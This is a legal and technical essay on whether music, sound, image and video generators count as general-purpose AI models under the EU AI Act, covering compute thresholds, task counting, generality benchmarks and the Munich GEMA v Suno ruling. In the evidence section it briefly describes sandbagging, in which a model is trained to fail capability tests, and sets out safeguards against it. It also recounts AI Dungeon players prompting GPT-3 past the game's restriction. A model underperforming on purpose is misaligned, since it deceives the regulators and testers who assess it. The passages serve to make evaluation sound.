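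This defence works well for models far from the threshold. A chatbot developer at 10^25 FLOP and a student at 10^20 can both tell which side they are on without careful measurement. The defence is much weaker close to the threshold, because the image generator's result depends on an assumed utilisation and YuE's on whether one counts attention. Also, only the provider can easily check compute. Suno and Udio have not disclosed how they trained their models, so a songwriter or a rival cannot do the calculation. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, so even specialists in estimating compute could not be sure about more than a third of the candidates.

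Another problem is that as training methods improve, developers can build capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of them. Most of the published criticism concerns the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) argued that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining it. In 2025 the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a legal news service, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it.

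A year later, the Commission had still not settled the matter. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass 10^25.

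This evidence concerns how capable models are and applies only partly to their breadth. The clearest link between the two is distillation, in which a company trains a small language model to imitate a large one. The small model can keep much of the large one's range, and the company can leave the large model's training compute out of its estimate. The small model may then fall below 10^23 FLOP but still write, translate and code well enough to be general-purpose under Article 3(63), so its provider would be wrong to rely on the compute estimate alone.

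For narrow tools, the error is usually in the opposite direction. The Commission's annex gives the peak speed of an H100 chip as 989 TFLOP/s, and at half that speed 512 of them exceed 10^23 FLOP in under five days. YuE's developers used 512 chips of a similar type to train their largest network. As computing gets cheaper, more companies whose models make only songs or only speech will cross the threshold and have to show that those models are in fact narrow.

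## Deciding whether a model performs a wide range of tasks

Compute and modality are only a provisional test of whether a model is general-purpose. Paragraph 20 of the European Commission's guidelines allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the indicative criterion is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has both qualities. A provider who wants its model excluded therefore has to disprove only one quality, while anyone who wants a smaller model included has to establish both.

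### The weight of the criterion

In its answers to questions about the guidelines, the European Commission describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". Specialised generators may fall under the exception more often than the rule. The guidelines give nine examples of models that are not general-purpose, and six of them meet the criterion, including a text-to-speech model and a song model. However, each of these six is not general-purpose only "if" it can competently perform no more than a narrow set of tasks, which a real provider would have to show.

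Article 3(63) does not contain the word "exceptionally". A court would ask whether a particular model fits the definition, and it should not matter how many other models had already turned out to be exceptions.

The AI Office's April draft, published in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), included a rebuttable presumption that the final guidelines dropped. For systemic risk, as Orrick points out, the provider still bears the burden of rebutting a presumption, and the guidelines set out a procedure for doing so. They have no equivalent procedure for a company that thinks its model is narrow. The company decides for itself and keeps its evidence in case the AI Office disagrees.

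In practice, the provider of a model above the threshold has to show that the model is an exception, because the Commission will start from the criterion and the provider holds the weights and training records. Below the threshold, the Commission would have to show that the model is general-purpose. If the dispute led to a fine, the Commission would normally have to prove the infringement, including that the model is general-purpose, and a compute figure would be weak proof against good test results. Most disagreements will probably end before that stage. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a news item on a later set of official answers, the AI Office expects its compliance dialogues with companies to intensify after August 2026.

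Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 3(63) means, including how finely to divide tasks and whether the Commission was right to use compute as its starting point. A case could reach the Court if a provider challenged a fine or a national court asked for a ruling. A judgment may be years away, because the Commission gained its power to fine only months ago.

### The words of the definition

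"Significant generality" may be another name for a wide range of tasks. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats consistent competence across a wide range of domains as sufficient. The phrase could also mean something separate, such as the ability to take on tasks that nobody planned for. A model trained to perform 200 fixed functions, such as reading barcodes, would then have a wide range but little generality. Courts usually prefer a reading that makes no words redundant, which favours the second reading. That reading helps the provider of a song model. Even if a court divided music into many tasks, the provider could argue that its developers trained the model for all of them.

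A provider cannot rely only on its model producing nothing but audio, or being optimised for music, to argue that the model is not general-purpose. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier set of answers, states that a model with a single modality, including audio, can be general if the modality is "flexible enough", and that a model tuned to excel at one task can also be general.

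The word "competently" sets a minimum quality. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) gives the example of a basic autocomplete program, which could in theory finish a complex report but would do it badly. The Act does not specify whether to compare a model with the average person, a professional or other models. The Commission's only hint is its sound effects example, which gives no weight to speech that stops making sense over a brief conversation.

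The Act does not specify how many tasks make up a "wide range", though "distinct" rules out counting the same task twice under different names. Applying either term depends on what counts as a task, which the Act does not define.

### One task or three?

A song generator can produce a lullaby, an advertising jingle and a film cue. These are one task, making music, if tasks are counted by type of output, but three if they are counted by purpose, because the lullaby should send a child to sleep, the jingle should make a brand memorable and the cue should add tension to a chase. Dividing further by genre, language and length gives thousands of tasks. Under the broadest definition, even a large chatbot performs only one task, continuing a text.

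*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) describes the same problem. A system looks general if its purpose is given as "social media" and narrow if it is given as "next-token prediction". The paper proposes counting the tasks that outside users can ask for. A large company does its own accounting, sales and recruitment, but it is still specialised if it offers customers only a few services. On this view, a song model's internal work on harmony and pronunciation does not count. It is harder to decide whether the lullaby, jingle and film cue are separate tasks, because users can ask for each by name.

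A regulator could use an existing list of tasks instead. Uuk and colleagues looked at several, including BIG-bench, a set of 213 tests for language models, and the occupational database O*NET, which has about 300 intermediate work activities and 19,500 detailed tasks. O*NET lists "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. Uuk and colleagues also cite a 2022 proposal by Moës to classify a system as general-purpose if it could carry out about ten tasks from an official EU list. That threshold would be much harder to meet on a list of broad activities than on a list of 19,500 detailed tasks. Burden and colleagues note in a footnote that a regulator can get the same result from either kind of list by adjusting how many tasks make a "wide range". If neither the list nor the threshold is fixed, each side in a dispute can choose the count that suits it.

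The Commission seems to count tasks by function, meaning a model's inputs and outputs. On that reading, composing a lullaby, a jingle or a musical cue falls within one narrow set of tasks. In the April draft, the AI Office treated even a model trained only on computer code as potentially narrow, although coding includes writing, debugging and translating programs. The Commission left that example out of the final version.

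The Commission treats varied visual output as a sign that a model performs many tasks, but it doesn't apply the same reasoning to music, even though a song model's outputs are varied too. The best defence of this distinction is that people use pictures to explain machines, plan kitchens and sell shoes, whereas they mostly just listen to songs, but this is a difference of degree.

A more workable test would treat two tasks as distinct if competence at one gives little reason to expect competence at the other. A model that writes good lullabies can probably write jingles, so the two count as one task. Writing a cue timed to a particular film scene might be a second task, because the model has to follow the film. Answering a tax question is clearly distinct from both. The Act does not contain this test, but it fits the word "distinct", and providers can apply it by running experiments on their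 models.

### Attempts to define and measure generality

Researchers proposed several definitions of general-purpose AI while the Act was still in draft, and Uuk and colleagues collected five. Most require a system to perform many tasks but add different conditions. Gutierrez and colleagues, and Campos and Laurent, include systems that can do some tasks for which nobody specifically trained them. Gahntz and Pershan focus on the lack of a specific intended purpose, which would exclude most song generators. Engler and Renda emphasise training on especially large datasets and easy adaptation to new tasks, criteria that some song generators could meet. In a 2022 survey of EU start-ups that Uuk and colleagues cite, 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition of the time, and 13% were not sure.

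Uuk and colleagues then compared four ways to identify a general-purpose system:

- Quantity: how many distinct tasks it can perform.
- Performance: how well it performs them, usually on benchmarks.
- Adaptability: how easily it takes on a new task, for example from a description or a few examples. A face recognition system cannot start recognising other objects this way.
- Emergence: whether new abilities appear as developers increase its size or training. Such abilities suggest generality, but their absence proves little.

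They suggest treating a system as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any of the four, but prefer to use all four together. Passing one would not be enough under the final Act, since a model that does many things badly could pass on quantity without being competent. Adaptability is probably the most useful for a song model, because a tester can try to teach it something unrelated to music.

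Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, define a general-purpose system as one that learns by self-supervision and has no specific task beyond what that training requires. They acknowledge that developers also build some self-supervised systems for specific tasks, so the training method alone does not show whether a song model is general-purpose.

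Burden and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. Their report is one of six from a pool of 15 outside experts that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran from September 2024 to June 2025. It gives the authors' views, not the Commission's. From a list of 14 cognitive abilities, they select four: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Their test battery has more than 16,000 questions, and a language model rates how much of each ability every question requires. A model's score for an ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. Burden and colleagues suggest tying these levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. An authority would then average the scores or count how many abilities reach a pass mark.

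They tried this on 15 language models. The type of average made little difference, but the pass mark made a large one. Eight models reach 3.5, four reach 4.0 and only one reaches 4.5. These are five of them:

| Model | Average score | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
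| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper does not set a pass mark, but it says that 4.0 fits people's intuitions and names GPT-4o as a model that would qualify. However, GPT-4o averages 3.90 in the paper's own results, so it would fail. LLaMA-3.1-405B would also fail, although Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough for the Act to presume systemic risk, which only general-purpose models can have. A pass mark of 4.0 therefore does not fit well with the Act. The underlying problem is that the scores depend more on how hard a question a model can answer than on how many kinds of task it can do. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT, was weak by later standards but could still do many kinds of task.

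The experts tested no music or image models. Their procedure first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, but they do not say whether this excludes a model that accepts only musical instructions. If it does not, the tester has to adapt the questions to the model, perhaps by asking it to sing the answer to a sum. A generator that simply set the question to music would rightly score close to zero.

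Another report in the centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines scores from benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, which test knowledge and coding. The combined score is meant to identify the most capable models for the systemic risk rules, so it is little help in deciding whether a song model is narrow.

### Evidence a provider could file

A provider above the threshold could present four kinds of evidence, which are much stronger together than separately.

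Training data is the first evidence to examine because the records already exist. In the April draft, the AI Office accepted that the modality or other characteristics of the data could be grounds for rebutting the Office's presumption. A useful record would list the types of recordings and text, their proportions and the weights from which training began. The starting weights matter because a company could continue training a language model on songs, truthfully report that it had used only songs, and still have a general model.

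Held-out tasks are prompts and recordings that the developer keeps out of training and uses for testing. Wang and colleagues explain that such tests work well for task-specific models because they have a clear target and a limited scope, and other people can reproduce the results. A provider who files only these results may show that a model makes good songs, but still hasn't shown the main point, that it does nothing else.

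Testing a model outside its intended use gives direct evidence of whether it can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider could ask it to hold a conversation, summarise an article, translate a letter and write code, then try to teach it a new task from a few examples. Testers need access to the model itself, without the website's filters. A provider also has an incentive to test half-heartedly, or even to train the model to fail, a practice known as sandbagging. Burden and colleagues recommend fixed settings, public test scripts, reworded questions and controlled access to the tests. Using an independent tester would make the results even more credible. Some abilities appear only with the right input, so failing these tests makes it unlikely that the model can perform a wide range of tasks but does not rule it out.

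The same kind of test can count against a provider. In the April draft, the AI Office said that its example of a speech-only model should be classed as general-purpose because benchmarks showed it could do a similar range of tasks to general-purpose text models.

The last kind of evidence is how developers use the model. The provider's case is stronger if they build only karaoke apps and game soundtracks on it, but a developer using it to answer customers' phone calls shows that it has at least one unexpected ability. Wang and colleagues note that benchmark tasks often differ from what people do with general-purpose models, so records of real use can reveal abilities that the tests missed. These records are weaker evidence that a model is narrow, because price, licence terms and filters also affect what developers do with it.

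### Why restricting the interface does not make a model narrow

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, used OpenAI's GPT-3 language model for fantasy role-playing. Uuk and colleagues describe how players found prompts that gave them access to GPT-3's other abilities, which the model had kept even though the game had only one purpose.

The test in Article 3(63) is what a model is "capable of", regardless of how its provider places it on the market. The European Commission says that the rules for general-purpose models apply whatever a model's ultimate use. The Lisbon company's website accepts only requests for songs, but its model can still write code, and the company could remove the restriction overnight. To make the model narrow, the company would have to change the weights until the model lost its other abilities, and then test that they were gone.

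A provider might reply that the definition also requires a model that "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems". Burden and colleagues mention that cryptographic checks could tie a broadly capable model to a single product, such as a particular robot, and the provider could argue that nobody can integrate such a model into anything else. This argument is better than pointing to a filter, but it confuses what the provider permits with what the model is suited to. It would also let a company avoid Chapter V by locking a very capable model into its own app, which is hard to reconcile with recital 97 on models built into their provider's own products. The Court has not yet decided the point.

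Interfaces and added software can also make a narrow model look broad. If the Tallinn company connected its song model to a separate chatbot that drafts lyrics, its website could write poems and perhaps answer questions, but the song model would be no more general. Burden and colleagues therefore want authorities to specify which tools and components a model may use during testing. To classify the song model, a tester would disconnect the chatbot and supply the lyrics by hand.

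## Classifying music and sound generators

In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a model trained specifically to make music from text prompts, including lyrics, using 10^24 FLOP. The model meets the indicative criterion because its training compute is ten times the threshold and the Commission counts singing as speech. However, the Commission does not consider the model general-purpose if it can only competently make music from such prompts.

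In this example the lyrics are part of the prompt. A person or another program has already written them, and the model has to pronounce the words and set them to a tune. The example does not cover a model that also writes the lyrics.

### Instrumentals and sound effects

The guidelines give no example of an instrumental generator. The closest examples are models for playing chess and for forecasting the weather, also trained with 10^24 FLOP. Neither can generate language, or images or video from text, so neither meets the criterion, and the Commission treats their narrow range of tasks as confirming this. The same reasoning applies to a model that makes only instrumental music. Its provider needs little evidence, whereas the provider of a model that generates singing and is above the threshold needs evidence that the model is narrow.

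Some music falls between the two, such as a choir singing only "ah", or the word-like sounds that a model trained on pop records may produce. In its sound effects example, the Commission counts even the model's incoherent speech as generating language, and considers the poor quality only when it asks what the model does competently. A music generator whose output sometimes contains recognisable words would therefore probably meet the criterion, even if its developer never meant it to sing. One that produces only "ah" probably would not, because "ah" is not language.

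| Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Generates language | Meets the criterion | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs with lyrics | Yes, by singing | Yes | No, if it can only make music |
| Instrumental music | No | No | No, unless it proves broadly capable |
| Sound effects with incoherent speech | Yes, but badly | Yes | No, if it can only make sound effects |

The Commission criticises the content of the sound effects model's speech, not how it sounds. A song generator can pronounce words flawlessly without being able to determine their content.

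### From a prompt to a song

Commercial music companies publish little about their models, but a court case has made part of one design public. GEMA, the German collecting society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued the American company Suno. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) describes Suno's system in its judgment as a user interface with two kinds of neural network behind it, a transformer and a diffusion model.

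To prepare the training data, Suno combined each recording with its title, genre, lyrics and other details, then converted the result into tokens. As in YuE, each audio token represents a short slice of sound, here about 10 to 50 milliseconds, and encodes properties such as loudness, timbre and whether someone is singing.

A transformer continues a sequence of tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

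p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

If there were only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Other software then picks one, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The network always gives the same probabilities for the same input. Only the pick is random, which is why one prompt can lead to many different songs.

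To train a diffusion model, developers add artificial noise to recordings, and the network learns to estimate how much of the signal is noise. To generate music, the model starts from noise, estimates the noise, subtracts part of it and repeats the process on the result until little noise remains.

The court does not explain how Suno divides the work between the two networks. The transformer may generate a plan for the song, as the language model in ACE-Step 1.5 does.

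### When a component or a wider audio model changes the answer

The Munich Regional Court I calls Suno's networks collectively "the model". This is harmless in a copyright case, but classification under the AI Act may depend on which network one considers.

The part that turns tokens into sound has a narrow function in almost any design. Developers may reuse it in speech, music and game software, but it does the same job in each.

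The part that plans the song needs more care to classify because it may be either of two kinds of language model. One is a network trained from scratch to turn lyrics into musical tokens, which is structured like a chatbot but was not trained to write ordinary text. The other is an existing text model that the music company has adapted. A tester can tell them apart by disconnecting the sound component and asking the planner ordinary questions. If it answers them well, the planner may itself be a general-purpose model, and attaching a sound component does not make it less general. If the music company uses another developer's planner unchanged, the duties under Article 53 stay with that developer.

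A single audio model could also do several jobs. The European Commission gives separate examples of models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, make music and make sound effects, and treats each as narrow if it can do nothing else. It does not discuss a model that does all four. These tasks are distinct, since skill at transcription gives little reason to expect skill at making music. But there are only four of them, and a model could do them all while relying on people to write or speak every meaningful sentence.

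An audio model is more likely to count as general-purpose if it composes its own speech. A voice model that can explain a recipe, translate a question and discuss football has the range of abilities that led the Commission to include language in its criterion. Its provider would struggle to argue that it is narrow just because it outputs only sound.

A provider can test whether a song model has knowledge beyond music by giving it a subject instead of lyrics. If the model itself writes a song about changing a tyre with the steps in the right order, it has learned something about changing tyres. One such song proves little, but correct verses on tax, chemistry and Portuguese grammar would make it hard to claim that the model only makes music.

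### Suno's model on the public facts

The judgment concerns versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator. Its technical description answers some of the questions that matter for classification.

| Question | Public information |
|---|---|
| What does it produce? | Songs with vocals, from lyrics or a description |
| What was it trained on? | Millions of complete recordings, with metadata |
| What were its starting weights? | Random numbers |
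| How many parameters does it have? | Undisclosed |
| How much training compute did it take? | Undisclosed |
| What writes the lyrics if the user gives only a description? | A separate language model |

Rolling Stone reported in March 2024 that Suno's music model used OpenAI's ChatGPT for lyrics and titles. In November 2024, Suno announced its own lyrics model, ReMi, with version 4. A separate lyrics model does not make the music model more general, but ReMi would need its own classification.

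Version 4 can generate singing, so it meets the modality half of the criterion, but whether it meets the compute half is a guess. If "millions" means 10 million three-minute songs, with 50 slices a second and eight tokens per slice, the training data contains 7.2 × 10^11 tokens. By the 6PD shortcut, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, the size of YuE's larger network, would pass 10^23 FLOP after a little over three passes through the data. With one token per slice, it would need about 26 passes. Both are plausible, and neither estimate includes the diffusion model's compute.

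Suno gave the court one clue about its model's size when it argued that the parameters lack the space to store even 1% of the training data. This sets only a loose upper limit, because ten million songs in a common MP3 format take up roughly 29 terabytes, and 1% of that would hold about 144 billion parameters at two bytes each.

The starting weights are more informative. According to the Munich Regional Court I, Suno began with random parameters and adjusted them using tokens from its music data. A model trained this way cannot have inherited a chatbot's abilities, which is good evidence that it is narrow. However, the court groups several networks together and had no reason to ask whether one of them had a different origin. Based on public information, Suno's music model is probably not general-purpose, but only Suno has the records and access needed to confirm this.

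### GEMA v Suno

Copyright law applies to Suno whether or not its model is general-purpose. GEMA filed a claim against Suno on 21 January 2025, according to *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The claim concerned six compositions, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA sought an injunction, information about how Suno had used the works, and damages.

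Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the songs. It had copied them from YouTube by getting around a "rolling cipher", which hides each file's real address behind a frequently changing link. The main dispute was whether the trained model still contained the songs. Suno maintained that its weights held only general musical patterns.

GEMA's staff and lawyers tested this by entering each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Latino Pop". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered 338 prompts for the six songs, repeating the same prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno's generator makes two recordings for each prompt. For each song, GEMA then gave the court the output that showed the copying most clearly.

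Suno objected that complete lyrics determine the number of syllables and the stresses, which pushes the model towards the original tune. The judges listened to the recordings, compared the scores and found matching melodies, chord progressions and bass figures that were too long and complex to be chance. They concluded that the model had memorised the songs. In their view, a work counts as copied if the weights fix it in a form that technical means can make audible, even if it doesn't exist as a separate file. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court compared this with MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail.

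Suno's objection has some merit, because anyone who makes 352 recordings and keeps the closest will find a better match than someone who makes one. But a model that had learned nothing specific about "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would be very unlikely to reproduce its verse, refrain and interlude in the right key, even in several hundred attempts. In *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, another law firm, Morrison Foerster, expects the repeated prompts to be a focal point on appeal.

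GEMA lost one claim, which relied on the right German law reserves to authors to make a work available at a time of the listener's choosing. The court held that a song that may take 176 attempts to retrieve is not available in this way. GEMA won instead under a broader right to communicate works to the public.

The exception for text and data mining did not help Suno, for two reasons. The court accepted that it covers copies made to convert recordings into a form that software can analyse. The exception does not cover copies that remain in the weights, because those serve no further analysis. Suno also lacked lawful access to the recordings, because it had bypassed YouTube's protection to get them.

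Because the training took place in the United States, the court applied American law to that part of the claim and rejected Suno's fair use defence. Two American judges had accepted the defence for Anthropic's and Meta's language models, but in those cases no one had shown outputs substantially similar to the works. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* points out that only collecting societies, not individual songwriters, can bring claims over foreign training to Munich as GEMA did, and only if the claims are linked to a German case.

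On 31 July 2026 the court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works in training and in its model, and to stop offering them through its service in Germany. Each breach could cost up to €250,000. Suno must also disclose its use of four of the works and the revenue from them, and pay damages still to be calculated. The judgment is not final. Suno disagreed with it and was considering an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026).

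The court declined to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance, but *Like Company v Google*, a case already before the Court of Justice, may affect the result. Simmons & Simmons explain that the case could clarify the mining exception and what counts as a copy.

None of these findings depends on how many tasks Suno's model can perform. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* notes that the same Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 for storing and reproducing song lyrics. OpenAI, which has appealed, sells some of the broadest models in the world, but their breadth was no defence, and neither was the apparent narrowness of Suno's model.

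### Do Suno and Udio owe training summaries?

The AI Act requires a copyright policy and a summary of training content only from makers of general-purpose models, but news coverage can give the impression that every music company must publish a summary. Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act’s rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026) names Suno and its competitor Udio as examples of providers, then explains these duties without addressing whether either company makes a general-purpose model. It later describes the duties as sitting "with the model-makers", which omits the general-purpose condition. If the two companies' models can only make music, the Commission's example suggests that the duties do not apply to them.

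Suno itself relied on Article 53 in its defence in Munich. It argued that the article defines the scope of the mining exception, and that a provider who publishes the summary for a general-purpose model meets all of copyright law's requirements and so needs no licence. The argument is surprising because Suno has good grounds for saying that Article 53 does not apply to it. Suno probably made it to avoid licence fees, even though being classified as general-purpose would bring paperwork that a narrow model avoids. Defendants often make inconsistent arguments, so this one is weak evidence of how Suno classifies its model. The court's account of the argument also identifies no summary that Suno had published.

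The court rejected the argument. According to Morrison Foerster, it read Article 53 as referring to existing copyright law without widening the exception, and considered that the summary exists to help rights holders enforce their rights. Listing scraped recordings in a summary does not make the scraping lawful. The court also cited the code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can sign voluntarily to show compliance with the Act. Under the code's own terms, following it does not amount to complying with copyright law. Morrison Foerster mention no finding on whether Suno's model is general-purpose, and the court did not need one because the defence would fail either way.

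Publishing a summary or signing the code would suggest that a music company sees its model as general-purpose, but would not prove that it is, because a cautious company might do both for a narrow model. The lack of a summary for Suno's version 4 is also inconclusive. The model was on the market by early 2025, so even if it is general-purpose, its summary is not due until August 2027.

The music industry's main organisations have concentrated on what the summaries must contain. In 2025, a coalition including IFPI (record companies), CISAC (authors' societies), ICMP (music publishers) and IMPALA (independent labels) called the Commission's implementation of the copyright rules a "betrayal" of the Act's objectives. According to Music Business Worldwide, the coalition said the template for the summaries would not provide "sufficient" transparency. But a more detailed template would not help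 the coalition's members if their most direct competitors do not have to fill it in.

### Should song models be outside the rules?

One argument against classifying music generators as general-purpose AI models is that buyers of a song model need little documentation. Suno licenses its generator to others, but those customers know to expect songs. The wording of Article 3(63) also supports excluding these models. A model that can only make music does not perform a wide range of distinct tasks merely because it was trained on a huge number of recordings or has millions of users.

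The argument against is strongest for the training summary. Suno used millions of complete recordings, which it needed because fragments do not show how a piece develops over several minutes. The generated tracks reach the same listeners as the originals, so music generators compete more directly than most chatbots with the people whose work they were trained on. Music Business Worldwide reports that in June 2026 the streaming service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads.

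GEMA also had advantages that most musicians lack. Its songs were famous enough for judges to recognise, it had staff to enter hundreds of prompts, and it says Suno admitted before the lawsuit to training on GEMA's repertoire. A little-known songwriter might never learn that a model had copied her work.

She would not have learned this from a summary either, because it need not list individual recordings. But a summary could have shown that a company took its music from YouTube, and in Munich the source of the recordings was enough by itself to rule out the mining exception. That information is just as useful to a rights holder deciding whether to sue when the model generates only songs. This is a good reason to ask lawmakers to extend the summary requirement to specialised models, rather than to classify song generators as general-purpose, which would also require documentation that few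 of their customers need.

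## Classifying image and text generators

A text-to-image model meets the indicative criterion if its training uses more than 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission concedes that models for images or video "typically exhibit a narrower range of capabilities and use cases" than language models, but includes them because of the variety of pictures they can produce.

How much of the picture the model has to supply is a better reason to distinguish text-to-image models from upscalers than the variety of pictures they produce. An upscaler adds detail to a picture that already has a subject and a composition. A text-to-image model receives perhaps ten words, and everything else in the picture, from the shapes of the objects to the lighting, depends on its training. Generating varied pictures does not necessarily mean performing varied tasks, just as generating both lullabies and jingles does not.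 Upscaled pictures also have many uses, from family albums to satellite maps, yet the Commission treats upscaling as a narrow task.

### Upscalers, logo makers and editors

The Commission's guidelines also include a model that fills in damaged or missing parts of images (inpainting). Like the upscaler, it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and neither model is general-purpose if it can do only its one job.

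The inpainting example is the less certain of the two. A model can repair a scratch across a wall by continuing the pattern, but it has to invent a missing face. Some inpainting tools also accept a written description of what to add. If a user can mask the whole photograph and type "a castle at dusk", the tool is effectively a text-to-image generator. The example is most certain for a model that takes no text and cannot work without the surrounding picture.

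Suppose a company trains an image generator from scratch on photographs of shoes, kettles and furniture, for use in online shops. A tester could ask it for a map of Lisbon, a labelled diagram of the heart and a wedding portrait. If all the results look like catalogue items, the company has a good case that its model is narrow. A logo generator is slightly harder to classify because logos can depict almost anything, but drawing a lighthouse and a lion in the same flat style is still one task. Few companies are likely to use 10^23 FLOP to train either kind of model, so most makers of such tools will probably fine-tune someone else's general model.

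A developer who trains only on licensed stock photographs cannot argue on that basis that its model is too narrow to be general-purpose. A large stock library covers surgery, weddings, machinery and maps, and licensing the pictures does not narrow that range. The licences make the copyright policy and the training summary easier to write, but the provider must still produce both.

Many photo editors run on models that take a picture and an instruction, such as "make the sky orange". The Commission's list covers text-to-image generation, not changes to an existing image, but providers cannot rely on that distinction if the model can also draw from text alone, even if the app has no button for it. A simple check is to upload a blank white image and ask for a castle. The duty to mark generated content has an exception for some editing tools, but that exception does not affect the classification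 of the model.

### Tasks that nobody trained the model for

Research published since the guidelines offers a stronger reason to treat some picture models as general. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether Google's video generator Veo 3 could do tasks that, as far as they knew, nobody had trained it to do. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second clip solved the task. They generated 18,384 videos. For 62 tasks they made twelve attempts each and judged success themselves, and for seven they measured performance more formally. The 62 tasks included upscaling and inpainting, which the Commission uses as examples of narrow tasks.

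Veo 3 found a legal route through a 5×5 maze within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Veo 3's best edge-detection score over ten attempts was 0.77, while a specialised model reaches 0.90. It did worse than chance on visual analogies that involved rotating or reflecting an object.

Article 3(63) requires competence, but the 62-task survey used a lower standard. Wiedemer and colleagues took even one success in twelve attempts as a sign that the model had the ability. The service they used also has a language model rewrite each prompt, and they think this rewriter probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. However, they found that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone. Anyone classifying the video model should still switch off the rewriter where possible, just as a tester disconnects a chatbot from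 a song model.

*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026), a more independent test from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compared 20 models on 11 published benchmarks, using 500 images from each. The image generators had to answer in pictures. To pick out an object, a generator had to paint it white and everything else black. To estimate depth, it had to make nearer things brighter, and to count, it had to put a red dot on every object of a given kind. Fixed software then converted the pictures into scores.

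| Model | Picking out an indirectly described object (overlap, out of 100) | Picking out objects in manga (overlap, out of 100) | Error in indoor depth | Average counting error (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 70.3 | 55.4 | 12.8% | 7.3 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 41.6 | 28.4 | 11.2% | 8.6 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 5.6% | Failed |
| FLUX.2-dev | 21.8 | 9.2 | Failed | Failed |
| Seedream 4.5 | Failed | Failed | 13.1% | Failed |
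| Best specialist tested | 62.5 | 18.0 | 4.5% | 16.7 |

Google's Nano Banana 2 beat the specialised models at everything here except depth. Qwen-Edit-2511 came close to the best specialised model on depth, but its developers had trained it on depth examples, so this ability was planned. The makers of the commercial models do not disclose their training data, and Di and colleagues acknowledge that those models may have been trained on similar examples. Four other generators, including BAGEL and OmniGen2, produced no usable answer on any benchmark.

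A model's failures are as useful for classification as its successes. FLUX.2-dev can make pictures from text but could not count or estimate depth, so skill at drawing is little evidence of skill at either. The three are therefore distinct tasks in a fairly strong sense, and a model that does all of them competently has a much better claim to generality than one that only draws in many styles. A regulator also cannot infer the range of tasks a model can do from the type of output it produces, and this applies to video as well. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) compared how well video generators solve mazes. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 96.5 for fidelity on ordinary mazes, and a fast version of Veo 3.1 scored 43.2.

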